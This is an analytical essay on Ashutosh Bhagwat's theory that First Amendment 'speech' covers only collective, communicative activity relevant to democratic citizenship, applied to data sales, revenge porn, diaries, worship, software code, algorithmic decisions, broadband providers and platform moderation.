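# Ashutosh Bhagwat on the Meaning of "Speech" in the First Amendment, and on Code, Algorithms and AI Output

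## Why the meaning of "speech" became a legal problem

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same rule to states and towns through the Fourteenth Amendment. The text doesn't define speech, and for most of the twentieth century judges managed without a definition. They decided hard cases one at a time and left alone whole fields of law that regulate words, such as contract and perjury.

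Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks this can no longer work. His faculty profile, *Ashutosh Bhagwat*, lists books including *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020) and *Killing the Messenger: The War on Social Media* (2025), and a clerkship with Justice Anthony Kennedy, who later wrote one of the Supreme Court opinions that trouble Bhagwat most. In *When Speech Is Not "Speech"* (Ohio State Law Journal, 2017), Bhagwat argued that the First Amendment covers only collective, communicative activity relevant to democratic citizenship. He starts his case for that definition by diagnosing what the Supreme Court has done without one.

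### Coverage and protection

Free speech lawyers distinguish coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, from protection, which is how strongly it shields an activity that it covers. A speaker whose activity is covered can still lose. As Simpson (2016) points out in *Defining 'Speech'*, one may classify libel as speech and still think its harms serious enough to justify restricting it.

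The strength of constitutional protection depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Where no special right is at stake, courts apply rational basis review, a lenient test for ordinary regulation that the government nearly always passes. A ruling on whether the First Amendment covers an activity can therefore settle a case before anyone has looked at evidence of harm.

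Bhagwat takes the idea of coverage from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004), Schauer observed that most regulation of language raises no First Amendment issue. Securities law dictates what a company must tell investors and punishes it for misleading them. A person who asks someone else to commit murder is guilty of solicitation, a crime that consists of words. Schauer also cites antitrust law, most of the law of evidence and much of labor law. The government doesn't have to meet a demanding test in these cases because the First Amendment, in Schauer's phrase, "does not even show up in the analysis".

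It is harder to explain why the First Amendment does not cover these kinds of communication. Simpson describes a habit of mind, the "Subtractive Approach", in which lawyers and philosophers assume that all communication is speech and then make exceptions. But Bhagwat notes that most of Schauer's examples fit no exception that the Supreme Court has recognised. Schauer's own explanation is that politics, culture and economics, more than any theory, determine where people think of raising the First Amendment and where they succeed. Bhagwat concedes that this may accurately describe what courts do, but he objects that a judge cannot use such an amorphous set of social factors to decide a case in which a litigant raises the First Amendment somewhere new.

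### A test for conduct, and none for words

The Supreme Court has a test for the limits of First Amendment coverage, but it applies the test to conduct. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a man had hung an American flag upside down outside his apartment, with a peace symbol made of black tape on both sides. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the display because he intended to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. Those two conditions became the Spence test. The other leading cases on these limits also concern conduct, such as burning a flag or wearing a black armband to school.

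Courts skip this inquiry for language. Bhagwat knows of no Supreme Court case that even examines whether every use of words is "speech". It is a little odd that a protester who burns a flag has to show a message and a likely audience, while someone who writes a private diary would apparently have to show neither.

Applying the Spence test to language would solve only part of the problem. It would exclude the diary but not the sale of a customer database, because the seller conveys facts to a buyer who understands them. Bhagwat sees such sales as the most pressing concern.

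### How the "coverage crisis" arose

Bhagwat calls this problem a "coverage crisis" and traces it to three moves by the Supreme Court, none of which is obviously disastrous on its own.

The Court has read "speech" widely. It held in 1994 that a cable operator's choice of channels counts as speech, gave internet communication the highest level of protection in 1997, and did the same for video games in 2011. Bhagwat accepts that some of these rulings are right, and the older record was flawed too, since in 1915 the Court gave motion pictures no protection. But he finds the treatment of data stunning.

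In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records in marketing. Pharmacies were selling data-mining firms records of what each doctor prescribed. The firms leased reports based on the records to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The state defended the law as a regulation of conduct. A federal appeals court had already accepted that argument for a similar law, comparing the records to a commodity such as beef jerky. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion rejected the comparison. Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, and that there was "a strong argument" that prescription records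 qualify.

The Court did not decide the point. It struck the law down because Vermont had singled out marketing, and the companies that do it, while letting many others use the same records. The law would have been unconstitutional for that reason even if the records were a mere commodity, just as a law forbidding trade magazines to buy ink would burden speech although ink is not speech. Bhagwat acknowledges that the passage on data is probably dictum, a remark that was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts, but he treats it as a reliable sign of where the doctrine leads.

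A reading of "speech" this broad needs exceptions, and until 2010 courts could create new ones. The Court had denied First Amendment protection to "fighting words" in 1942 and to child pornography in 1982, each time by weighing the slight value of the speech against the harm it did. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government asked the Court to do the same for depictions of animal cruelty. Congress had banned their sale, aiming chiefly at videos of small animals being crushed, and Stevens was convicted for selling films of dog fights. The Court called the government's method "startling and dangerous" and held that a category of speech must have a long history of being unprotected. Legislatures had long punished cruelty to animals but had no tradition of punishing depictions of it, so the Court struck down the statute.

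*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) made it harder to add to the list of unprotected categories of speech. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Court found no tradition of shielding children from violent stories and cited Grimm's fairy tales as evidence. Bhagwat considers this method plainly weak because history offers no guidance on new forms of communication, such as bulk personal data.

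The Supreme Court still had to choose a test for laws that regulate covered speech, and it chose the strictest option in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about outdoor signs. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let residents put up "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet for as long as they liked. Signs directing people to a church service or similar event could be no larger than six square feet and could stand only from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. A small congregation with no building of its own broke the time limits and sued. The Court held that a law is content-based if on its face it draws distinctions by topic or message, and that every such law must pass strict scrutiny, even if the motive behind it is benign.

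All nine justices agreed that Gilbert should lose, but three of them disagreed with the rule. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, Justice Breyer wanted to treat content discrimination as a "rule of thumb", and Justice Kagan would have reserved strict scrutiny for laws that carry a danger of illegitimate purpose. They were worried about the rule's practical effect, since laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Bhagwat counts one modern free speech case, perhaps two, in which a law has done so at the Supreme Court.

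### A law against selling browsing histories

Suppose a state forbids internet providers from selling customers' browsing histories without their consent. Federal rules would have required providers to get that consent, but Congress cancelled them in the spring of 2017.

A provider challenging the state law would first rely on *Sorrell*. A browsing history is a list of which sites a household visited and when, and selling it gives those facts to the buyer. If disseminating information is speech, the First Amendment covers the sale.

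The state would then look for an exception. Browsing histories are not obscene, do not incite violence, and, being true, do not defame anyone. No legislature in 1791 or 1868 routinely suppressed anything like them. Before *Stevens*, the state could have asked for a new exception on the ground that these sales add little to public debate and do considerable damage to privacy, but it can no longer make that argument.

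The next question is the level of scrutiny. A judge has to look at what a file contains to know whether selling it breaks the law, because the provider may sell weather records but not browsing records. Under *Reed*, that distinction looks content-based on its face, so the law is presumptively invalid. Even a sincere wish to protect privacy does not lower the level of scrutiny.

The state could still argue that the law passes strict scrutiny, and a court might well accept privacy as a compelling interest. The provider would answer that a right to opt out would restrict less speech, and that the law leaves supermarkets and credit card companies free to sell records that are just as revealing. Gilbert's sign code failed strict scrutiny for a similar reason, because the town had strictly limited directional signs while allowing larger signs that cluttered the streets just as much.

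Classifying the sale as "commercial speech", which receives roughly intermediate scrutiny, may not save the law either. In its original, narrow sense, the term means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A browsing history is the product being sold, like a newspaper, rather than a proposal to sell it.

The first step in this argument is the weakest, since the Supreme Court has never held that personal data is speech. In *Sorrell*, the Court also suggested that Vermont might have protected confidentiality through "a more coherent policy", one that allowed sale or disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances. A general ban on selling browsing histories is closer to that policy than Vermont's law was. But its breadth would help a state only if heightened scrutiny already applied. Bhagwat puts ordinary sales of personal data outside the First Amendment's coverage, so a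 state regulating them would not face that scrutiny.

### The data economy and the return of *Lochner*

Bhagwat argues that such doctrine would have been a mistake in any period, but that the internet makes it untenable, partly because speech can now do more harm. In 1960, someone whose neighbours learned private facts about them could move to another city. Today a future employer will find those facts with a simple search, and a court order to remove them may achieve little. As this harm has grown, the Court has narrowed the means of preventing it.

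The other part of the explanation is that personal data is now perhaps the key commodity in the economy, and people give it to Google and Facebook in exchange for services. When firms sold steel and bread, a legislature could regulate commerce without regulating information. Bhagwat sees a rule about what a company may do with its customers' data as a rule about the terms of a sale, but under current doctrine it is also a content-based restriction on speech. Regulating internet access raises the same problem, because it also involves controlling flows of data.

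This is what he means by a return to *Lochner*. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract, a right that the justices had read into the Due Process Clause. The name now stands for a period, ending in the 1930s, when judges overrode economic legislation that they thought unwise. If nearly every rule about data must pass strict scrutiny, judges regain through the Free Speech Clause much of the power to strike down economic legislation that they gave up in the 1930s. Kessler and Pozen (2018) also make the comparison in *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment*, where they write of "First Amendment Lochnerism" and connect its recent surge with the rise of an information economy.

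Justice Kennedy had anticipated the charge. In *Sorrell*, he quoted Holmes's statement, in his *Lochner* dissent, that the Constitution does not enact the free-market philosophy of Herbert Spencer, and added, "It does enact the First Amendment." This reply has some force against Vermont, because the state had openly said it wanted to weaken one side's sales message, and plenty of valuable expression is produced for profit. It is weaker against Bhagwat because the First Amendment restrains economic regulation of data only if data is "speech" in the constitutional sense, which is the point he disputes and which *Sorrell* left open.

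### What later rulings have changed

The Supreme Court has since softened *Reed*. Austin, Texas, had stricter rules for signs advertising something located elsewhere than for signs advertising something on the premises. A billboard company argued that the ordinance was content-based because an official has to read a sign to know which rule applies. The Court disagreed in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). It said that having to examine speech does not by itself trigger heightened concern, and that a content-based law is one that discriminates by topic, idea or message. The Congressional Research Service's *Refining Reed* explains that Austin's code did not single out any subject matter. Justice Thomas, who wrote *Reed*, dissented with two colleagues and held to its broader wording.

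In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court went further in one respect, applying intermediate scrutiny to a law that applied to websites based on their subject matter. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices upheld the law under that standard, reasoning that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults is incidental.

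Neither ruling gives much support to the browsing-history law as drafted above. *Paxton* relies on an old category of unprotected speech, material that is obscene for children, and personal data falls into no such category. *City of Austin* is more promising because a legislature could define the forbidden sale by where the seller got the information, covering anything a provider learns by carrying a customer's traffic, and argue that the law singles out no topic. A court might accept that argument, though a case about billboards does not require it to.

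Schauer's *Out of Range* (2015) raises a more basic doubt about the diagnosis. It argues that speech far from the boundary, the kind nobody connects with free speech, is treated the same now as it always was. If so, the crisis is confined to the boundary. Bhagwat offers evidence that the boundary is moving. A federal appeals court struck down a rule requiring companies to disclose whether their products contained minerals from the war in Congo, a securities regulation of the type Schauer had used to illustrate uncovered speech. Duke University's *What 21st-Century Free Speech Law Means for Securities Regulation* (2023) reports that free speech challenges to regulation are increasingly successful and that securities law is now among their targets.

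The softening of *Reed* can make laws that regulate speech easier to defend, which makes Bhagwat's warning somewhat less urgent, but courts still have to decide what counts as speech. Even under a more lenient test, a law can be hard to defend. In the 1990s, a federal requirement that cable companies carry local television stations had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Defending it took two trips to the Supreme Court and a long factual inquiry, and four justices still voted to strike it down.

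## Bhagwat's definition and the cases that test it

A dictionary can't settle whether a private diary is "speech", because the word can mean either any use of language, which includes the diary, or communication, which requires an audience and so excludes it. (The audience can be absent, as a book's readers are.) Bhagwat finds both readings plausible, so he looks to the rest of the First Amendment for guidance.

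### The neighbouring rights

After two clauses on religion, the First Amendment lists the freedom of speech, the freedom of the press, the right to assemble peaceably and the right to petition the government. The Supreme Court has called these four rights "cognate", and Bhagwat uses the three that are easier to understand to work out the meaning of "speech". A printing press is a tool for communicating views to others. An assembly requires more than one person. A petition goes to officials, and historically citizens often wrote and presented petitions together. Each of these three activities involves more than one person, has some expressive element and is closely tied to citizenship.

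Bhagwat infers that speech is a right of the same kind, "a right to communicate to others in one's capacity as a democratic citizen". On his view, the First Amendment therefore covers an activity only if it is collective, communicative and relevant to democratic citizenship. This is a version of the self-government theory, which values free speech mainly because citizens need it to govern themselves.

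If the comparison includes the religion clauses, which are in the same sentence, the neighbouring rights are no longer all collective and political, because one of those clauses protects individual conscience. Bhagwat answers this objection in *Our Democratic First Amendment* with the drafting history. George Mason, a Virginian who had refused to sign the Constitution because it lacked a bill of rights, circulated a list of amendments. Assembly and petition were number 15, speech and the press number 16, and religion number 20. James Madison took most of his proposals almost word for word from Mason's. On June 8, 1789, he offered Congress separate sentences for religion, for speech and the press, and for assembly and petition. By late July, Congress had combined the speech and press sentence with the assembly and petition sentence. The Senate added the religion clauses only on September 9,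 without explanation.

This is good evidence that the drafters thought of religion as a separate topic, but weaker evidence of what they thought speech was for. Madison's proposal also put speech and the press in a different sentence from assembly and petition, and rights listed together need not have a single purpose. Bhagwat also points to the semicolon that divides the religion clauses from the rest. But his 2017 article prints the Amendment with a second semicolon, after "press", which by the same logic would separate speech from assembly.

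Others read the same materials differently. Kendrick (2018), in *Use Your Words*, writes that the legal scholar Robert Bork thought the text and history too indeterminate to show what freedom of speech means. Bork instead based his self-government reading on the argument that a constitution that sets up representative government implies a freedom to discuss politics. The Heritage Foundation, in its guide to the Constitution, likewise finds that founding-era history gives no clear rules on when the freedom yields to other concerns. Not every democratic reading sets religion aside. According to *Book Review* (2016) in the journal *Judicature*, Burt Neuborne's *Madison's Music* treats the First Amendment as a "chronologically organized blueprint of democracy in action", and the Amendment's text starts with religion.

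### How much counts as political

Bork's narrow version of self-government would have protected speech about formal policymaking but not literature, art or science. Bhagwat includes all of these, whether or not they discuss politics, along with anything else that helps shape citizens' values. He reasons from popular sovereignty that the people cannot control the government if the government controls what they know and believe.

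Bhagwat's definition also covers private conversation, since people work out their political values with friends at least as much as in public. He goes further than some other democratic theorists. Kendrick cites Robert Post as a theorist who leaves out purely private speech. In *The Unfortunate Consequences of a Misguided Free Speech Principle* (2024), Post still treats the public sphere as the most important practice for constitutional purposes.

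Another criticism of democratic theories is that they focus too much on speech. Abu El-Haj argues in *How the Liberal First Amendment Under-Protects Democracy* (2022) that this focus hides the importance of taking part in politics through conduct, so disruptive assemblies get less protection than disruptive speech. Bhagwat shares this concern, noting that the Supreme Court has not relied on the Assembly Clause since at least 1983 and that courts now treat public gatherings as speech cases. The criticism is compatible with his reading of the word "speech".

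### Prayer, diaries and a church in a school

Solitary prayer falls outside the definition because it is not collective, and because a judge could not count it as communication with a deity without taking a theological position. A private diary falls outside because it has no intended audience. Bhagwat grants that these activities matter and shape the values of the people who engage in them, but he replies that the same is true of running a marathon or joining a quilting bee, and neither of those is speech. He allows that notes for a future article may deserve some protection as preparation for speech.

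He admits that the diary is largely a thought experiment, since nobody is likely to face prosecution for keeping one. Other constitutional rights also fill part of the gap, since the Free Exercise Clause covers prayer and the Fourth Amendment limits searches of private papers. But a law that criminalized writing down certain secular opinions at home would be neither a search nor a burden on religion. Bhagwat says that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which forbids punishing people for possessing obscene material at home, would seem to rule out the likeliest prosecution of a diarist. But *Stanley* is a First Amendment case, which makes it an awkward precedent for him. He could distinguish it by arguing that Stanley's films, unlike a diary, were made for an audience.

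Group worship has divided judges. In 1994 a congregation called Bronx Household of Faith asked to hold Sunday services in a public middle school, and New York City's refusal led to twenty years of litigation. In 2011 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, voted two to one to uphold the city Board of Education's rule against using schools for "religious worship services". Judge Leval's majority opinion held that the rule excluded a type of activity, much as a school might exclude martial arts matches or livestock shows, and that people remained free to pray or sing hymns there. Judge Walker dissented, arguing that conducting a service is itself protected expression.

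Bhagwat thinks the majority had things "exactly upside down", because it allowed the solitary prayer and excluded the collective event. He also objects to its relabelling of expression as conduct. The Supreme Court has since rejected that move for conversion talk therapy, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2026) notes. Bhagwat considers worship services relevant to citizenship, since many citizens express and develop their values there. He finds it a closer question whether services are communicative, because Quaker worship is mainly silent and Catholic services were for centuries mostly in Latin, which almost no parishioner understood. But most modern services consist largely of people communicating with one another, so he concludes that a rule excluding all services burdens speech. The city could still argue that it needed the rule to avoid establishing a religion.

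This works against a blanket ban, but it would do little for a silent congregation that sued alone. A strict reading of the definition might cover a Baptist service and exclude a Quaker meeting. A judge who had to decide how far each liturgy communicates would be in the "theological quagmire" Bhagwat warns about.

### Shopping records

A company that sells its customers' shopping histories is communicating with the buyer, so whether the First Amendment covers the sale depends on its relevance to citizenship. Bhagwat thinks private individuals' shopping habits, used by a firm to sell targeted advertising, have no such relevance, even on the broadest view of politics. A state could regulate the sale on a minimal showing of public harm, and the loss of privacy would be enough.

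Bhagwat's definition still covers some data, including scientific data, aggregated data about people's habits, personal information about public officials, and lists of voters and donors. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the boundary harder to apply. For example, statistics drawn from a million households are covered even though one household's purchases are not.

His example also specifies what the buyer does with the data. Suppose a political campaign buys the same shopping records to decide which voters to approach. Bhagwat does not discuss such a sale, but the records would serve much the same purpose as a voter list, which he thinks the First Amendment covers. If that purpose brings the sale under the First Amendment, coverage depends on the buyer's plans as well as on the information. A legislature could respond by banning only sales for commercial use. Such a ban would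 resemble the Vermont law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Sorrell*, although on Bhagwat's view heightened scrutiny would not apply to the banned sales.

### Revenge porn

Revenge porn is the posting of sexual images of a former partner without their consent. Bhagwat agreed in 2017 with the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman that existing doctrine almost certainly protected it. As with browsing histories, no historical exception to First Amendment protection applies, and a ban is content-based. The Supreme Court had also ruled twice for media companies that published the names of sexual assault victims, largely because the companies had obtained the names legally, as former partners usually have with the images.

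Bhagwat thought such bans were unlikely to survive strict scrutiny, but at least one soon did. *Revenge Porn and the First Amendment*, a law review comment, reports that in August 2018 Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the state's ban under strict scrutiny and declined to create a new category of unprotected speech. States may therefore need his definition less than he supposed, at least to defend these bans.

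Bhagwat himself argues that revenge porn is not "speech" at all when its victims are private figures, because its personal and intrusive mode of communication adds nothing to political or cultural discussion. His argument does not depend on the misogyny of the message. He accepts that the images may reflect political or cultural values about women, and says the First Amendment would cover the same content if the person shown had consented. In his view, the state may punish the betrayal, much as a court may hold someone liable for breaking a contract by speaking.

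The definition probably does not produce this result. Two similar photographs might appear on the same website, one posted with the subject's consent and the other without. Both communicate to the same audience, and a viewer may be unable to tell which is which. If the first is culturally relevant enough to be covered, the second can hardly be excluded for lacking relevance. Consent matters enormously to the person pictured because posting without it injures them, so the exclusion seems to rest mostly on a separate judgment about harm.

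Bhagwat could reply that one should ask what the intrusion by itself contributes to public debate. But one can divide a great deal of speech in this way. A speaker who humiliates a neighbour while arguing about immigration adds nothing to the argument, yet Bhagwat would surely want the speech covered. He borrows his test from *Chaplinsky*, the 1942 case on fighting words, in which the Court called such words "no essential part of any exposition of ideas". Weighing value against harm, as the Court did there, has much to recommend it, and revenge porn may be the best case for it. But the Court gave up that method in *Stevens*, and a definition of coverage was supposed to come before any weighing.

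The comparison with contract has a narrower problem. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to recover damages from newspapers that had broken a promise of confidentiality. The case fits a former partner who breaks a confidence, but not a stranger who finds the picture online and reposts it, because the stranger made no promise.

Koppelman (2015) justifies regulating revenge porn in democratic terms, which Bhagwat's argument about betrayal does not do. Koppelman argues that free speech law should help to produce citizens with the confidence to take part in public discussion, and that revenge porn stigmatises its victims and threatens many more people with the same treatment. This reasoning is hard to limit to revenge porn, because openly misogynist arguments can also drive women out of public debate, and Bhagwat would keep such arguments within First Amendment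 coverage.

### Thought without an audience

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor, instead finds it "highly intuitive" that a diary qualifies, and counts this against democratic theories. Her "thinker-based" theory holds that free speech chiefly protects each person's interest in the free development and operation of the mind. Bhagwat answers that her theory may be a strong philosophical defence of free speech in the abstract, but is not an adequate basis for defining "speech" in the Constitution.

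That answer depends entirely on his argument from the neighbouring rights, and it is in tension with his reason for including art and science. He includes them because a government that controls its citizens' values defeats popular sovereignty. A ban on writing certain thoughts in a diary would also be an attempt to control citizens' values, and his definition excludes the diary only because it requires collective activity.

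The privacy scholar Neil Richards makes a similar point from within democratic theory. He defends "intellectual privacy", the ability to develop ideas and beliefs away from other people's unwanted gaze or interference, and argues that self-government depends on autonomous individuals who have it. Bhagwat agrees that thinking comes before speaking and that democracy needs autonomous citizens. But he says the First Amendment has never protected everything that precedes speech. Gathering information, for example, is often essential to speaking, yet in *Houchins v. KQED* (1978) the Supreme Court distinguished the right to communicate information from a right of access to it. Bhagwat does not rule out a theory that protects thought as an adjunct to speech.

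*Houchins* gives him only limited support, because it concerned a broadcaster's request for access to a county jail, and refusing to open a jail is quite different from forbidding people to think or write. The Court may also be moving toward Richards's view. *Free Thought*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds signs of an expansive doctrine of freedom of thought in two recent decisions, including *303 Creative v. Elenis*, though it describes the doctrine as shielding religious actors.

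Kendrick's reply to sceptics helps show what divides these positions. The sceptics say that speech is no different from other conduct because any act can communicate. Larry Alexander, one of them, notes that shooting the mailman may convey frustration with the mail service. Kendrick replies that language communicates with a precision and efficiency that other acts lack, and that people can hardly share an abstract idea or a hypothetical case without it. This can be true of language in general even if some sentences do it poorly, just as birds in general fly even though some cannot.

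This supports Bhagwat's emphasis on communication and explains why words are special better than the quilting bee does. It supports the rest of his definition less. Kendrick holds that which speech a right should include depends on the value one thinks the right serves, not on the distinctive power of speech. Someone who chooses autonomy or the search for truth will draw a different boundary from someone who chooses democracy. She also observes that children need words partly to work out for themselves what is bothering them, and a diary can do that for an adult.

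### Theory, precedent and judicial discretion

Schauer was describing existing law when he doubted that any existing theory could explain which speech the First Amendment covers. Bhagwat answers that judges need such a theory, but that does not show that his own fits the law. He wants to change part of the law, and his definition does not fit one large area of it, commercial advertising. The Supreme Court extended protection to such advertising in 1976, in a case about prescription drug prices. Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that many people may care as much about shampoo as about elections, but that this does not bring information about shampoo within the First Amendment. Under Bhagwat's definition Rehnquist was right, at least about speech that does no more than propose a sale. But the Court has since enlarged the category of commercial speech to include some discussion of public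 issues, and Bhagwat declines to draw a simple conclusion about the enlarged category.

Bhagwat denies that the change is radical, relying on Genevieve Lakier, a historian of free speech law. In *The Invention of Low-Value Speech* (2015), Lakier argued that the idea of a few unprotected categories dates only from *Chaplinsky*. Before then, the government could not restrain any speech in advance, even obscenity, but it could punish most speech afterwards on a minimal showing of public harm. Punishing political speech required a stronger showing. Bhagwat's scheme has the same two levels but defines political speech much more broadly.

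The history shows that judges once ranked speech by its public importance. But in Lakier's account all speech, including the lower-ranked kind, was safe from prior restraint, and Bhagwat sets that rule aside when he draws the parallel. If language outside the First Amendment's coverage gets only rational basis review, it could have less protection from prior restraint than it had in the nineteenth century.

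Bhagwat's broad idea of politics also gives judges a good deal of discretion. Simpson, who doesn't discuss Bhagwat, argues that applying criteria for "speech" takes interpretive judgment, which can let in the biases a definition should restrain. A judge who thinks like Bork could find little political value in a video game, while another could find some in almost anything. Kendrick documents the second tendency. Alexander Meiklejohn, an early champion of the self-government theory, began with a narrow view of political speech and later widened it greatly. Harry Kalven predicted in 1964 that courts would find it hard to resist moving from criticism of officials to public policy and then to art.

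One way to limit this discretion is to presume that all speech is protected unless someone shows otherwise. Kendrick cites Eugene Volokh's *The Trouble With "Public Discourse" as a Limitation on Free Speech Rights* (2011) as a defence of that approach. She replies that its supporters still have to exclude blackmail and insider trading, and need some set of values to do it. Judges therefore exercise discretion under either approach, but under the presumption, a judge who is unsure leaves the speaker protected. Bhagwat's definition contains no such default, and he accepts that it will sometimes require "careful and nuanced analysis" where a clear rule would be preferable. If a judge gets that analysis wrong, a speaker whose work has no obvious connection with politics or culture could lose nearly all First Amendment protection.

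## Software code and algorithms that select content

Bhagwat's 2017 article discusses software in one paragraph, which begins with the philosopher J.L. Austin's observation that people sometimes use words to change social reality as well as to describe it. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding becomes married, and an employer who says "You're fired" ends a job. The government may forbid close relatives to marry and may punish a discriminatory dismissal, even though both acts are performed with words. Bhagwat thinks the same reasoning applies to regulating software's functional effect, meaning what code does in the world as distinct from what it tells a reader.

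His example is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption, and Eric Corley posted it on his hacker magazine's website with an article about it. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans offering the public technology designed mainly to defeat such protections. A trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and to stop linking to other sites that carried it. The Second Circuit upheld the order. It accepted that code can be speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But a computer can also run the code, which lets someone who knows nothing about programming copy a film. The court held that the law targeted only this function.

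Bhagwat says that such results "seem unrelated to the First Amendment", because the government is regulating a change in the world and not speech as such. The Second Circuit still applied the First Amendment, because Corley could not take down the working program without also taking down the text that programmers read. The court treated this loss of text as an incidental burden on speech, applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, and ruled for the studios.

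The difference matters when a government wants to stop people publishing code as well as running it. Posting source code for other programmers is collective and communicative, and Bhagwat counts scientific knowledge as relevant to citizenship. Under his definition, the First Amendment might well cover publishing a program even if it doesn't cover running it. His short paragraph doesn't address this.

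### Telling function from "conduct"

Bhagwat thinks courts often avoid hard First Amendment questions by relabelling expression as "conduct", as in the worship case, a habit he has written about before. Courts have applied the label to disclosing data and to donating to terrorist groups, although donations to political candidates count as protected association. A government lawyer could misuse the word "function" in the same way, because a pamphlet that starts a strike also has an effect on the world.

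Bhagwat offers no test to prevent this, but his examples suggest one, which is whether the same law would apply if someone produced the same effect without words or code. Discrimination law can apply whether an employer dismisses a worker by saying "You're fired" or by changing the locks. The copyright statute in *Corley* applies to a physical decoding device as well as to a program. New York City's rule on worship services fails the test, because little would remain of most services without the words, songs and gestures. A ban on the strike pamphlet fails it too, because the pamphlet works only by persuading its readers.

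Later in the article Bhagwat uses "functional" in another sense. He describes defective maps, charts and product instructions as entirely functional, and concludes that the First Amendment does not bar holding their makers liable. But a bad chart causes an accident only because a pilot reads and believes it. *Corley*'s distinction doesn't remove the chart from First Amendment coverage, so Bhagwat must rely on his other point, that charts have nothing to do with politics or culture. By the same reasoning, software resembles the chart when it shows a driver a wrong turn and DeCSS when it steers the car itself.

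The article does not discuss automated decisions about people, but its distinction applies fairly easily to the simplest ones. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants and rejects those below a threshold, and a state forbids racial discrimination in lending. The law would apply equally to a loan officer who made the decisions by hand. It regulates the refusal to lend, just as employment discrimination law regulates the dismissal of an employee. On Bhagwat's approach, the bank would have no First Amendment defence, even if the software's designers regarded the scoring formula as an expression of their opinions. The same is true of a program that rejects job applications.

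The functional argument helps less if a company sells its scores to landlords and employers, because the company is then telling buyers something about a person. Bhagwat would need his argument about shopping records, that such data has no bearing on citizenship. A state might also require the bank to explain each rejection or to publish an account of how its software works. Those duties would compel the bank to speak, so they need a separate defence. Companies already invoke the First Amendment against AI statutes, as xAI, founded by Elon Musk, did in its 2026 suit against Colorado's AI law. A court that followed Bhagwat would have to separate any duties about decisions from any duties to speak.

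### Broadband providers

Other algorithms select which third-party messages a person sees. The constitutional argument about them concerns editorial rights, which are a publisher's or platform's rights to choose, exclude, order and emphasise content, including content made by others. In 2017 Bhagwat considered whether broadband providers have these rights.

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted "net neutrality" rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from taking payment to favour some traffic. Two providers objected that the rules forced them to transmit speech they might disagree with. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the claim in 2016.

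Bhagwat finds the court's reasons poor. The court said nobody had thought that nondiscrimination rules raised a First Amendment problem for common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must carry everyone's messages. He calls this circular, because the dispute was about whether the government could make providers common carriers. The court added that customers would not attribute a website's content to their provider. But viewers don't think Comcast endorses both CNN and Fox News either, and the Supreme Court had recognised cable operators' editorial rights in the 1990s. The court also noted that providers had not limited access to websites in the past. Bhagwat replies that a company may be willing to carry almost everything and still object to white supremacist or jihadist sites.

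He still agreed with the result. His own test is whether protecting editorial control in the particular circumstances advances the democratic goals of the First Amendment. He thinks it plainly does for newspapers. Providers, by contrast, had no history of blocking content for ideological reasons, and they had market power over the connections people use to get political information. Their motives were technical and financial. Comcast had interfered with file-sharing services because they used a lot of bandwidth, and charging websites for priority was a way to make money. Bhagwat therefore concluded that the First Amendment did not cover the discretion they wanted. In a footnote he recalls making a similar argument about cable operators in 1995.

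The FCC has since repealed those rules, and in January 2025 another federal appeals court struck down a later version on statutory grounds, leaving the constitutional question open.

### Platforms and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Bhagwat takes a different view of social media platforms, which he thinks should have substantial editorial rights, though probably fewer than print newspapers. He reached this conclusion in his 2021 article *Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?*, whose abstract appeared on The Volokh Conspiracy. He defends these rights at greater length in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, a chapter of *Killing the Messenger* (2025).

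By then the Supreme Court had decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate content, in response to complaints of bias against conservatives. Texas required viewpoint neutrality, and Florida barred platforms from banning politicians and journalists. Trade associations sued, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether moderation is expressive. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had properly analysed the challenge to each law as a whole.

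It also gave those courts guidance. Six justices agreed that the First Amendment protects people who compile others' speech from having to include messages they would rather leave out, even if they accept nearly everything else. The six also agreed that a government cannot justify such a requirement by wanting to balance the marketplace of ideas. Five of them applied these principles to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, including the algorithms that rank posts.

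Bhagwat compares ranking to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories, and reads the decision as protecting ranking without qualification. The majority was more cautious, and said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' online behaviour, without regard to independent content standards. Many people's objections to social media are about that kind of ranking.

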